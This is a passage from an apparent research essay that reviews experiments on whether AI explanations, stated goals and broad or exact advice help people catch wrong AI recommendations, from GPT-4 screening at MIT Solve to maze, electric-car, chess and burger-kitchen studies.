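GPT-4's verdict clearly helped people separate the stronger submissions from the weaker ones. Adding the justification didn't help them further, and the small differences between the last two columns could easily be chance. Although there were 3,002 decisions, only 48 submissions had scores, so a few unusual submissions could shift the result.

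*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a conference version of the study, reaches the same conclusion. People did better with either kind of AI help than alone, and the justifications increased compliance without improving quality. Lane and colleagues also worry that justifications lead people to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

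A 2026 revision of the study reports less favorable results for the justifications. It measured people's decisions against those of four human experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology company Okoone. By that standard, the AI's verdict alone improved people's decisions, but the verdict with a justification did not. The journalist Heather Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the revised paper as finding that people followed the AI's rejections disproportionately, "substantially increasing false negatives", meaning proposals that reviewers rejected but the experts would have advanced. According to Okoone, people with justifications also advanced fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected. Neither account gives the rates, so it is unclear how many good proposals the reviewers lost for each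 weak one they stopped.

When reviewers become stricter without becoming more discerning, they avoid some mistakes but make others. Suppose they consider 100 judgement-based rejections, and the justifications lead them to reject 12 more submissions than they otherwise would. If the experts would have advanced six of those 12, the justifications have prevented six mistakes and caused six others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. (The 12 roughly matches the experiment, but the six is invented.) At this stage of a competition, rejecting a good proposal is worse than advancing a weak one, because the outside judges can still turn down the weak proposal but will never see the good one.

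AI can still be useful for screening. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that the organisation received more than 2,900 applications in 2025, and that its AI tool halved screening time without lowering the quality of evaluation. It also warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unusual ideas. An organisation can use the AI's verdicts without showing reviewers the rationale for each one.

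### Why the argument was hard to resist

GPT-4 might reject an app for booking clinic visits because the application says little about the problem and has no clear plan for reaching patients. A reviewer who checks will probably find both faults, since most early-stage proposals have them. But GPT-4 could have written an equally fluent paragraph about the team's local knowledge and the size of the need. The verdict can be wrong even if every sentence in the justification is true, because it depends on whether the faults outweigh the strengths. The reviewer can check that judgment only against their own opinion.

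By contrast, a reviewer can check a justification stating that the venture has no prototype, because the application form asks about the venture's stage of development. This may be why justifications made so little difference to rejections on matters of fact, since people could check those verdicts with or without them.

Lane and colleagues found that people agreed with GPT-4 more when its justifications were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. But consistent justifications could still be wrong. GPT-4 had assessed every criterion from the same application, so a single misreading could turn up in several paragraphs that seemed to support one another.

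A reviewer may give GPT-4's agreement too much weight for a similar reason. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports on MIT research into people who mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. A reviewer who finds a proposal a bit vague and then reads GPT-4's paragraph about its vagueness learns little new, because both opinions come from the same few pages.

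Reading a 200-word justification takes most of a minute, yet people who had one decided about as quickly as everyone else. Unless they skipped the justification, they must have spent less time on the application. The revised paper, as quoted by Wright, describes this as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

Lane and colleagues thought they had some evidence of the opposite, at least for rejections on matters of fact. They recorded mouse clicks as a sign of engagement, and concluded that people who engaged more with a submission were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when they had its justification. Their figures don't really support this, because in all three groups, people who clicked more were more likely to reject these submissions, as GPT-4 recommended. The link was weaker in the group with justifications than among people working alone. People also chose how much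 to click, so a reviewer may have clicked more because the submission was confusing.

According to Okoone, the researchers suggest showing reasons to accept a proposal next to reasons to reject it. The reviewer could then compare the two arguments, but might be no better able to choose between them if both are fluent, so the idea would need testing.

### Earlier and later studies

Researchers had seen this pattern before chatbots became common. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's recommendations improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, like the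 merely persuasive reason in the small model at the start.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, support the finding that explanations rarely improve accuracy. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw an AI's answers with explanations did better than people working alone, but no better than people who saw only the answers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that human-AI teams did not perform significantly better or worse when the AI explained itself. These averages combine very different explanations, so the few that make an answer easy to check could still help.

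The evidence that explanations make people accept more wrong advice is less consistent. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations had no detectable effect on how often people accepted wrong advice. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts another experiment, which Ruth Cohen and colleagues first presented under the title "The Persuasion Paradox". People caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that its answer was right. In August 2026 the researchers posted a revision in which the differences among the four kinds of support they had tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). They also removed the word "persuasion" from the title. The gap may well be real, but this experiment can't establish that it is.

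Expertise seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice, though MIT Solve's affiliates got little from theirs. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that in a study of skin diagnosis, non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026), which appears to cover the same study, adds that explanations may do more harm than good in some situations. A clinician looking at a photograph of a mole can check the AI's account against independent knowledge, much as the pharmacist can with "haloperidol, for gout". Knowing how MIT Solve runs its competitions may help a screener much less in judging whether an idea is promising.

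Explanations can also make people reject more advice without making them better at judging it. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which some explanations highlighted gender and others highlighted task-relevant information. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias, but those decisions to overrule it were no more accurate than the others.

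### What a wrong explanation leaves behind

These experiments all measure the decision that the advice was about. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) also measured how people performed afterwards. In its experiment with 160 people, some of the AI's explanations were wrong even though its advice was right. The wrong explanations made people perform worse while working with the AI. They also led people to adopt faulty reasoning about the task, and these people did worse later when they had to work without the AI.

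This harm is hard to notice because the advice is right, so a person who follows it has no reason to question the explanation. An organisation that counts only wrong decisions would also miss the problem, at least until someone has to decide alone. False explanations also damage the knowledge people need to detect and correct mistakes. If a system recommends the right drug but gives a trainee pharmacist a false account of what the drug does, the trainee will be worse at catching the system's next mistake.

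Spitzer's result seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' finding that people benefited from partly wrong mathematics explanations. The kind of error probably explains the difference, since Spitzer's participants picked up faulty reasoning rather than faulty arithmetic.

Something similar could have happened at MIT Solve. A person who reads a dozen arguments for rejecting vague proposals may start applying GPT-4's standard to proposals they judge alone. People passed about five percentage points fewer submissions in the second half of their session than in the first. Fatigue or practice could explain that equally well, and people also decided about 25 seconds faster in the second half. Each person worked under two conditions, so some of those screening alone had already spent half a session with GPT-4. If they adopted its standard, the experiment understates how much the AI changed people's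 decisions.

### Were these justifications statements of purpose?

A defender of the hypothesis can correctly reply that GPT-4's paragraphs argued for a verdict without stating what it was meant to achieve. Every reviewer also already knew what the screening was for and had the five criteria available.

Reviewers who got the verdict without a written justification still saw whether GPT-4 had passed or failed the submission on each criterion, so they could tell a venture without a prototype from one that GPT-4 simply rated poor. That is closer to RoboLeader's "due to Potential IED" than to "change route". The experiment in effect compared a short pointer to the problem with the same pointer plus an argument, and reviewers did at least as well with the pointer alone. The result is therefore evidence against long arguments, but not much evidence about the value of stating a purpose. It also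 doesn't show that the pointer helped, because no group saw only an overall verdict.

However, the reply only partly defends the hypothesis, because these reviewers knew the purpose and the argument still swayed them. The last criterion is meant to save the judges' time for proposals that deserve it, but knowing that aim isn't enough to identify those proposals. The parent weighing a promotion against time with the children had the same difficulty. If the hypothesis holds, it probably holds for purposes concrete enough that the reader can see whether the action serves them, and the purpose of screening for general quality isn't that concrete.

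It can also be hard to state a purpose without making an argument. "Reject, to save the judges' time for ventures that are ready to treat patients" states a goal, but it also implies that this venture isn't ready. An AI system told to give only the purpose of its advice could still imply the claim that the reviewer needs to examine.

No experiment seems to have compared a stated goal with a written justification on the same task when some of the advice was wrong. McKendree's geometry study comes closest, but its tutor was reliable. MIT Solve's task could be adapted to make this comparison. One group would see only "reject". Another would also see one line stating the aim, such as "to keep places for ventures that have built something", and a third would see a 200-word argument. Some verdicts would be wrong, on matters of both fact and judgement.

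If the hypothesis is right, the one-line purpose about having built something should help people catch a wrong rejection, because they can check the application for a prototype. A stated purpose would probably make little difference when the verdict is about general quality. A fourth group, given an argument as short as the stated purpose, would show whether any advantage came from the purpose or just from having less to read. If people accepted as many wrong rejections with the one-line purpose as with the long argument, even on matters of fact, it would be hard to keep believing that stating a purpose protects anyone.

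## Maze puzzles and explanations that make an answer easy to check

A screener can look for a prototype in an application within seconds, but judging the whole idea takes far longer. That difference in effort may explain why only some explanations protect people from wrong advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. A large maze is hard to solve, but almost anyone can check a solution drawn on the page.

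The participants, all online workers, saw a maze with four exits and had to say which one they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route crossed a wall, so a person who followed it closely could catch the mistake.

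### Where the highlighted route helped

In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw the route. Within each half, 85 people worked on 30 easy and medium mazes, with six wrong suggestions, and the other 85 worked on 15 hard mazes. Participants learned whether their answers were right during training but not afterward.

The table shows how often a typical participant accepted a wrong suggestion on a typical maze. The figures are calculated from the statistical coefficients in *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop version of the study, so they would differ somewhat from plain averages.

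| Maze | Suggested exit only | Exit and highlighted route |
|---|---|---|
| easy (10 × 10 squares) | under 1% | under 1% |
| medium (25 × 25) | 20% | 9% |
| hard (50 × 50) | 67% | 27% |

The route clearly helped on the hard mazes. The difference on the medium ones could be chance, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit there too. On the easy mazes, people almost never accepted a wrong suggestion, so no explanation could have lowered the rate much. The lack of a difference there would therefore be expected whether or not the researchers' theory is right, though they take it as support because a route saves no effort on a maze that people can solve at a glance.

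Each maze has four exits, so someone who rejects a wrong suggestion still has to find the right exit. This makes the task a better test of how people recover from wrong advice than the usual two-option question. Accuracy on the hard mazes rose when people saw the route. The gain could have come from people finding the right exit after rejecting a wrong suggestion, from people accepting more of the right suggestions, or both. The published results don't separate the two.

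### The same route in words

In the second experiment, 170 new participants got the route as a written list, such as "left, left, up, right". The list gave the same information as the highlighted line, but readers had to trace every step on the maze. On both medium and hard mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about five times as high with the list as with the line. The list was neither better nor worse than no explanation, so a long explanation doesn't always persuade people the way GPT-4's paragraphs did at MIT Solve.

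A third, exploratory experiment made the errors on hard mazes even more obvious. For 16 people the line stopped when it hit a wall, and for another 15 it turned blue from that point on. Nobody in the blue-line group accepted a wrong suggestion, but with so few people, the true share who would sometimes accept one could plausibly be as high as 18%. Most real systems also couldn't offer a blue line, because a program that can detect that its route crosses a wall could discard the answer instead of showing it.

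Both experiments compared new participants with people from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to the different explanations. This is probably a minor weakness, because all the experiments used the same recruitment rules and the differences are large.

The fourth experiment varied the reward. Each of 114 people solved a set of hard mazes, half of them for a bonus of one cent per right answer and the other half for 50 cents. The larger bonus cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 2.5, and seeing the highlighted route cut them by a factor of about 12.

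The last experiment measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. They chose repeatedly between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller sum for a maze with its route as well. The smaller sum went up or down after each choice. By the workshop paper's estimates, people gave up about 27 credits for the highlighted route on a medium maze and about 10 on an easy one. A separate group gave up about 25 credits for the highlighted route and seven for the written list.

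### When a check is worth making

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so overreliance is partly a choice. They put this in words, but the letters from the small model at the start turn it into a formula. The advice is right with probability p, so a check can only help in the remaining 1 − p of cases. Even then, the person has to notice the mistake (probability d, here given that they check) and find another way to the goal (probability r). If a right outcome is worth V and the check costs c in time and effort, checking pays when:

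(1 − p) · d · r · V > c

Suppose the advice is right 80% of the time, a right outcome is worth 10, and a person who checks has a 50% chance of both catching and repairing a mistake (d · r = 0.5). Checking is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 on average. If the effort of checking outweighs that gain, it makes sense to accept the advice without checking it.

A better explanation can lower c, raise d, or do both. The next table uses invented numbers, with r fixed at 0.8.

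| Situation | p | d | V | Worth of a check | Cost | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no explanation | 0.8 | 0.625 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.5 | no |
| mistakes easier to see, same effort | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.44 | 1.5 | no |
| less effort, mistakes no easier to see | 0.8 | 0.625 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.5 | yes |
| both, like the highlighted route | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.44 | 0.5 | yes |
| no explanation, double the stakes | 0.8 | 0.625 | 20 | 2.00 | 1.5 | yes |
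| highlighted route, very reliable AI | 0.98 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.5 | no |

The last row matters most for anyone who oversees a good AI system. When errors become ten times rarer, a check has to take a tenth of the effort to remain worthwhile, unless the stakes rise. A single mistake by an AI agent may do great harm, but V has to be a loss that the reviewer feels. A reviewer with a long queue spends time on every check, while the harm from a mistake usually falls on someone else.

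The formula leaves out the harm done when a check leads someone to reject correct advice. It also assumes that people can estimate d and c before reading the explanation. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, a position paper without an experiment, that people do decide whether to read an explanation by guessing what they will get out of it, and that they often guess badly. Someone who has used an assistant for weeks may skip its explanations because they believe they already know how it works.

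V also includes more than money. About a quarter of the suggestions in the bonus experiment were wrong, so at the lower bonus even a perfect check earned an average of a quarter of a cent, less than one second's pay at the usual rate of $4 for 20 minutes. In the first experiment nobody could earn a bonus, yet people without the route still rejected about a third of the wrong suggestions on hard mazes. Perhaps they wanted to be right, or liked mazes, as a few of them said.

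This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute, because a researcher can explain almost any result afterwards by saying the effort or reward was different from what it seemed. Vasconcelos and colleagues had started with another task, in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They saw no large effect, stopped early, and concluded that five paragraphs were too easy to skim. They may well be right, and they registered their main maze predictions in advance. The maze results show that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is chosen to suit them, but they are weaker evidence of how often real tasks are like that.

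### Making people think, or making checking easier

Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people and found less overreliance than with ordinary explanations. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs also made people reject correct advice more often, so overall performance did not improve.

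*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations, which were meant to make people do some of the work themselves. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations led to less overreliance than no explanation, but full explanations reduced it further. On tasks like these, saving people effort seems to reduce overreliance more than making them do some of the work.

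### Explanations that let a person verify the answer

Fok and Weld make a broader claim than the maze researchers. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the AI's answer is correct. They define success as the person and the AI together doing better than either would alone.

They compare the ideal case to a well-known class of computing problems in which finding a solution is slow but checking one is quick. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take an enormous search, but you can check one by looking at each link once.

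Of the 29 earlier results they list, 21 involved explanations that did not allow verification, and the person and AI together never did better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In three more, the team did better than both, but it also did so when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing. The remaining five involved explanations that allowed verification, and the team did better than both in all five. One of those five is the maze study, so the mazes aren't independent support for the argument.

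Most of the failures involved explanations that showed which inputs had mattered to the AI. Fok and Weld give the example of a program that labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show what affected the program's output, but a reader who trusts them will miss the mistake. By contrast, a program that says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted source gives the reader enough to settle the question. Other tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, allow no such check because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

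Five successes out of five and none out of 21 is a striking pattern. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public. Someone who didn't know the results might have sorted a few differently. Their standard is also demanding, since an explanation can help people catch more mistakes without making the team perform better than the AI alone.

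Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found the reverse of the maze result. Explanations that showed which features had mattered reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. The two findings are compatible if the effect of an explanation depends on how much easier it makes checking an answer than finding one. People can check a line drawn through a maze without already knowing the way out. But to judge whether the AI weighed the right features, they need a rough idea of what the answer should be, which they lack on hard decisions.

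Giving people examples to compare may help too. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, feature-based explanations increased overreliance, while example-based ones led to better decisions.

### Showing the parts that the advice came from

Breaking advice into parts might make it easier to check, and the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues is a good test of this. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 about each car three times, once with the photographs, once with the technical details, and once with both. Everyone saw the third answer, which was the overall verdict, and half of the participants also saw the first two. Three car experts had decided which asking prices were reasonable.

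Each person judged 16 cars from a pool of 64. The photograph verdict and the technical verdict agreed on half of the cars and conflicted on the other half. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time in both halves, so people could not use agreement between the two verdicts to judge whether the AI was right.

| The two separate verdicts | Shown to the participant? | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
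|---|---|---|---|
| agreed | no | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| agreed | yes | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| conflicted | no | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| conflicted | yes | 69.4% | 46.7% |

When people could see that the verdicts agreed, they accepted more advice, both good and bad. They could barely tell good advice from bad with or without the extra verdicts (d′ was about 0.2 in both cases, compared with 2.2 for RoboLeader's best message). Seeing the verdicts conflict had no effect, though it might have served as a warning.

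The figures for wrong advice come from only eight cars in each half. Mishra and colleagues had predicted that the separate verdicts would help most when they conflicted. In a real system, conflict might also be a sign of error, and people could learn to use it. But their participants treated agreement as confirmation even though all the verdicts came from one model, which could have made the same mistake twice.

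A highlighted route also breaks an answer into steps from one square to the next, and a person can see whether a wall blocks each step. Splitting advice up helps only if the parts are easier to check than the whole. A part such as "The photographs suggest a reasonable price" is about as hard to judge as the full advice.

### Whether a stated goal makes advice easy to check

Vasconcelos said in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few kinds of explanation that are much easier to check than the task is to do, and added, "Maybe we need to build some." A stated goal could be one, since it takes a second or two to read.

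Everyone in the maze experiments already knew the goal was to get out, so "Take exit C, to get out of the maze" would have told them nothing new. The highlighted route helped because it showed whether exit C led out. Stating the goal makes advice easy to check only for someone who can already tell whether the advice serves that goal, as the pharmacist can with "haloperidol, for gout", or as the convoy leaders could when the commander told them which hazards had cleared. A buyer who is told "Turn this car down, to avoid overpaying" knows the goal but still has to work out what the car is worth.

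Stating a goal also exposes some mistakes better than others. Fok and Weld imagine a maze where the task is to find the nearest of three exits. A line to the recommended exit proves that a person can get there, but they expect that people would need to see the routes to all three to tell which is nearest. Likewise, stating the goal "for gout" exposes a drug that does nothing for gout, but it doesn't show that allopurinol is the best choice for this patient. So a stated goal should help people catch actions that cannot serve it more often than actions that serve it badly.

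A stated goal may do more than a highlighted route to help people find the right answer after they spot an error. A route that passes through a wall shows that the suggestion is wrong but leaves the person to search for the right exit, whereas "for gout" suggests other drugs to try. That means a higher r in the formula. Raising r from 0.6 to 0.8 makes each check a third more valuable, so people who know the purpose might have more reason to check.

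A maze with locked doors could test this. The AI would say either "turn left" or "turn left, to fetch the key", and some of its directions would lead away from the key. If the map shows where the key is, people who are told the purpose should catch more of the wrong turns and find the key by another path. If the map doesn't show the key, stating the purpose should not change how many wrong turns people catch, and it might make them more willing to follow one.

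## Broad guidance compared with exact moves

"Turn left, to fetch the key" gives a person both a move and an aim. An adviser could also say only "fetch the key". The person then has more to work out and will sometimes get it wrong, but can look for another route if the left turn is blocked. A few experiments have compared advice at different levels of detail. Most of them measure performance and learning, so they provide more evidence on how people recover from wrong advice than on whether they notice it is wrong.

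### Charging an electric car

In *Precise or Broad?*, Blaettchen and Sinchaisri used a game in which people drive an electric car along a highway and try to finish in as little game time as possible. Each percentage point of charge lasts one minute of driving. Traffic adds a random delay to each stretch of road, within a range the player can see. Running out of charge adds 300 minutes.

The player can charge at each exit. Each stop takes a fixed 30 minutes plus charging time, and charging slows down as the battery fills. Charging an empty battery to x% takes about 0.2 × x^1.55 minutes.

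Suppose the battery is empty, there is no traffic, and the next two stretches take 20 minutes each. By this formula, one stop to charge for both takes 91 minutes, and two separate stops take 102. If the stretches take 40 minutes each, one stop takes 208 minutes and two take 182. Playing well mostly means knowing when to combine charges and when to split them.

A computer worked out the best choice at every exit, and the groups received the same recommendation in different words. The precise version was "Exit at this stop and charge 60%". The broad version was "Charge enough to cover this segment and the next", which gave the goal but left the player to work out the amount.

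The first experiment had 90 participants. Scores ran from 0 for the worst possible time to 1 for the best. In the harder of two traffic conditions, people with precise advice averaged 0.95 in the last of three rounds with advice, and people with broad advice averaged 0.65. The precise group stayed ahead on the same map after the advice stopped. On a longer map, for which nobody had received advice, the broad group did slightly better (0.70 against 0.62), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

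Blaettchen and Sinchaisri also found that, among people who played almost perfectly while they had advice, 76% of those in the broad group kept playing that way afterwards, compared with 55% in the precise group. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because playing almost perfectly on broad advice takes some skill, whereas anyone can enter the number 60. The broad group's good players were therefore probably more skilled to begin with.

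The second experiment had 400 participants and five rounds, two with advice and three without. Some people stayed on the same map, with new traffic ranges in the last round, and others moved to a longer map. A third version of the advice added "assuming worst-case traffic" to the broad wording. The middle row of the table covers only people who got no explanation with their advice.

| Round | Precise | Broad, with worst-case wording | Broad |
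|---|---|---|---|
| last round with advice | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| no advice, same map, new traffic ranges | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| no advice, longer map (three rounds) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The 15-point lead of broad advice over precise advice in the middle row is statistically reliable. The precise group did best with the advice and worst without it, much like the Turkish students who practised with a plain chatbot. The extra wording about traffic didn't help in any of the three situations.

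### How much the setting has to change

Blaettchen and Sinchaisri had predicted from a mathematical model that broad advice would win only at moderate levels of change. In the model, a person who puts in effort e chooses the best action with probability α + βe while the advice is available. Precise advice has a higher α, because people can follow it without thinking. Broad advice has a higher β, because effort spent on it pays off more. In a later setting without advice, the probability becomes:

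e₂ × [λ + (1 − δ)²α + (1 − δ)βe]

Here e₂ is the new effort, λ is how much effort helps without any earlier advice, and δ runs from 0 for an identical setting to 1 for an unrelated one. What the person copied (α) loses value faster than what they worked out (βe), because the copied part shrinks with the square of 1 − δ.

The next table uses the paper's example values (α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 for precise advice, α = 0.3 and β = 0.6 for broad advice).

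| Later setting | After precise advice | After broad advice |
|---|---|---|
| identical (δ = 0) | 72.6% | 69.6% |
| half different (δ = 0.5) | 34.2% | 37.4% |
| unrelated (δ = 1) | 24.5% | 24.5% |

With these values, broad advice outperforms exact moves once δ exceeds 0.125. But the model assumes that people learn more from broad advice, and predicts only where that benefit should appear.

The experiments fit this pattern loosely. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri treated the longer map in the first experiment as different enough for broad advice to help, and the longer map in the second as too different. People in the first experiment had played the longer map once before, which may justify the distinction. But this theory is as hard to refute as the one about the mazes without a measure of difference fixed in advance. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri also say that people struggled on the new map, but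 people averaged 0.86, so they don't seem to have struggled much.

### Adding a reason to the exact number

About half of the 400 people also read a short reason for each tip. For example, a tip to charge for two stretches came with the reason that fewer stops save time, because each stop adds 30 minutes. A tip such as "Charge 60%" is goal-anchored advice when it comes with a reason like this.

For people who stayed on the same map, average scores after the advice stopped were higher in the precise group when the advice included a reason (0.87, compared with 0.75 without one). In the broad group, they were slightly lower with a reason (0.85, compared with 0.89). The reason also helped the precise group slightly during the advice, by about 2.6 points. Giving an exact action with its purpose therefore worked at least as well as giving the action alone while the advice lasted, and nearly as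 well as broad guidance afterwards. This is some of the most direct support so far for stating a purpose, but each combination of conditions had only about 33 people, and the benefit did not carry over to the longer map.

### Obeying the advice or adopting its aim

A player who charges 60% when told to may be following the advice or may have planned to charge 60% anyway. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri used inverse reinforcement learning to distinguish these cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for choices that maximise a given score, while the inverse method starts with a person's choices and searches for a score that would explain them.

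The researchers built seven possible aims from what players in a pilot study had written about their strategies. They included saving time, keeping things simple, avoiding breakdowns, combining charges and splitting them. The method gives each aim a weight, and a choice that serves the heavily weighted aims is more likely. While a player has advice, the chance of choosing the recommended action is:

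π + (1 − π) × (chance of choosing it from the player's own aims)

The letter π stands for compliance, the chance that the player simply does as told. Suppose a player's own habits lead to a 60% charge one time in five, but with the advice on screen the player charges 60% four times in five. Then 0.8 = π + 0.2(1 − π), so π is 0.75. If the player goes back to one time in five when the advice stops, it changed what the player did but not what the player was trying to do. (These numbers are invented.)

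Among 549 players, those given exact numbers followed the advice much more than those given broad advice. Once the advice stopped, players who had received exact numbers went back to simple habits and to worrying about running out of charge. Players who had received broad advice kept more of their interest in combining and splitting charges.

One of the seven aims, however, was to have enough charge for two stretches, which is nearly what the broad tip told people to do. Someone who remembered the tip and kept obeying it would look the same as someone who had understood it. The method recovered the compliance of simulated players almost perfectly, but those players chose in exactly the way the method assumes.

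Adding the reason also made people more likely to follow both precise and broad advice, as GPT-4's justifications did at MIT Solve. Greater compliance could only help here, because every tip was right.

### Warning a chess player, or giving the move

In an article about their 2025 working paper, *Action vs. attention signals for human-ai collaboration*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. The players ranged from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked the moment as critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

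When players saw the best move, they made better decisions at those moments. In the moves that followed, without help, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Poulidis and colleagues call this the "uncharted waters" effect. The bare warning improved the immediate decision less, but players also played better in the moves after it. Both kinds of help were better than none.

Strong players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the warning alone. Weaker players benefited less, much as "for gout" on a prescription helps a pharmacist more than a patient. A warning differs from a stated purpose, though, because it shows players where to think but not what to aim for. It is closer to giving RoboLeader's "due to Potential IED" message without naming the threat.

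Poulidis and colleagues think the recommended moves interrupted players' thinking and led them to put in less effort. The moves may also have led to positions that the players didn't know how to handle. For example, a chess program might recommend giving up a knight because it has calculated a win six moves later, but a player who just copies the move loses the knight without knowing how to reach the win.

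*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) gives some support for this second explanation. It points out that the best move is best only if the player also continues perfectly. Suppose the knight sacrifice always wins with perfect play, but a player would find the win only 30% of the time, while a quieter move would give that player a 60% chance. (These figures are invented too.) The quieter move is then the better advice. In simulations and in a study with human players, recommendations that allowed for how people play did better than the strongest moves when the adviser could step in only rarely. They mainly helped players of low and medium skill.

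So exact advice can be correct and still not suit the person who gets it. An adviser could recommend an easier move or explain the purpose of the hard one. The chess experiment did not test showing players a move together with its purpose, which is the condition most relevant here.

### Filling in the details of a pattern

In *The Forest for the Trees*, Szőcs, Zhou and Wu gave 97 people a puzzle of eight squares, paired inside four rectangles. Each square could be one of two colours. Each rectangle took one colour if its squares matched and another if they didn't. Squares and rectangles both contributed to a hidden score, and people had 20 tries per round to find a combination that scored well.

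One group's AI adviser recommended colours for all four rectangles, which Szőcs and colleagues call global advice. The other group's adviser gave local advice, recommending exact colours for two of the pairs and nothing for the rest. Each kind of advice cut the 256 possible combinations to 16. The researchers also chose scoring rules that made the two kinds about equally good, which makes the comparison fairer.

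Scores rose in both groups while they had help, and the global group outscored the local group by about three points. Both groups followed the advice equally often, but when they did, the global group improved on it by about five points more than the local group. A rectangle's colour leaves two ways to colour the pair inside it, so people with global advice had a small choice to make in every part of the puzzle. Local advice settled half the puzzle and gave no guidance on the other half.

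This result differs from the car game, where exact advice was better while it lasted, probably because "charge 60%" gave players the complete, correct decision and any change they made could only worsen it. In the puzzle, neither kind of advice was complete, so people had to work out part of the decision themselves.

Scores fell in both groups when the help ended, with no reliable difference between them, so the puzzle results are no evidence that global advice teaches more. The rectangles were also plainly visible. In most real problems the overall pattern is harder to see, and people might not know how to use advice about it.

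### A correct tip that looked wrong

Exact advice can fail much earlier, when people don't believe it. Lee and Sinchaisri's *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* examines an experiment in which 1,011 people ran a virtual burger kitchen. After the chef left, only a sous-chef and a slower server remained. An algorithm found that the server should cook two of the four burgers, and some players received the tip "Server should cook twice".

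Of the players who got this tip, 19% found the fastest possible solution by the last round, compared with fewer than 1% of everyone else. Yet only 24% to 48% followed it in any given round. Another group got a tip that earlier players had suggested, "Server should cook once", and 83% to 88% followed it. Many of them would probably have done this anyway. The better tip looked like a mistake because the server took 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef took eight.

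Lee and Sinchaisri read the comments of 247 people who had received the better tip. Some took it as a rule and built a plan around it. Others took it as a hint to use the server more, and one of them wrote, "I just didn't track the exact number of times". People can evidently turn exact advice into broad guidance by themselves. Still others tried the tip once, finished more slowly and gave it up. One player took 41 steps with the tip and 38 without it, when the fewest possible was 34. As with the knight sacrifice, the tip was only part of a good plan, and it could make results worse until the player found the other parts.

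A purpose such as "so that burgers don't pile up waiting for the sous-chef" might have persuaded more people to keep trying. The danger in this kitchen was people rejecting good advice, so a reason that only made them more compliant would also have helped.

### Advice that stops and advice that is wrong

None of these experiments deliberately gave people harmful advice.

| Experiment | Quality of the advice | What changed |
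|---|---|---|
| electric car | always the best choice | advice stopped; for some people the traffic or the map changed |
| chess | highly accurate | help came only at some moments |
| coloured squares | varied, because the adviser was still learning | advice stopped; scoring changed every round |
| burger kitchen | one tip was best, others were less useful | the chef left before the tips for the new kitchen |

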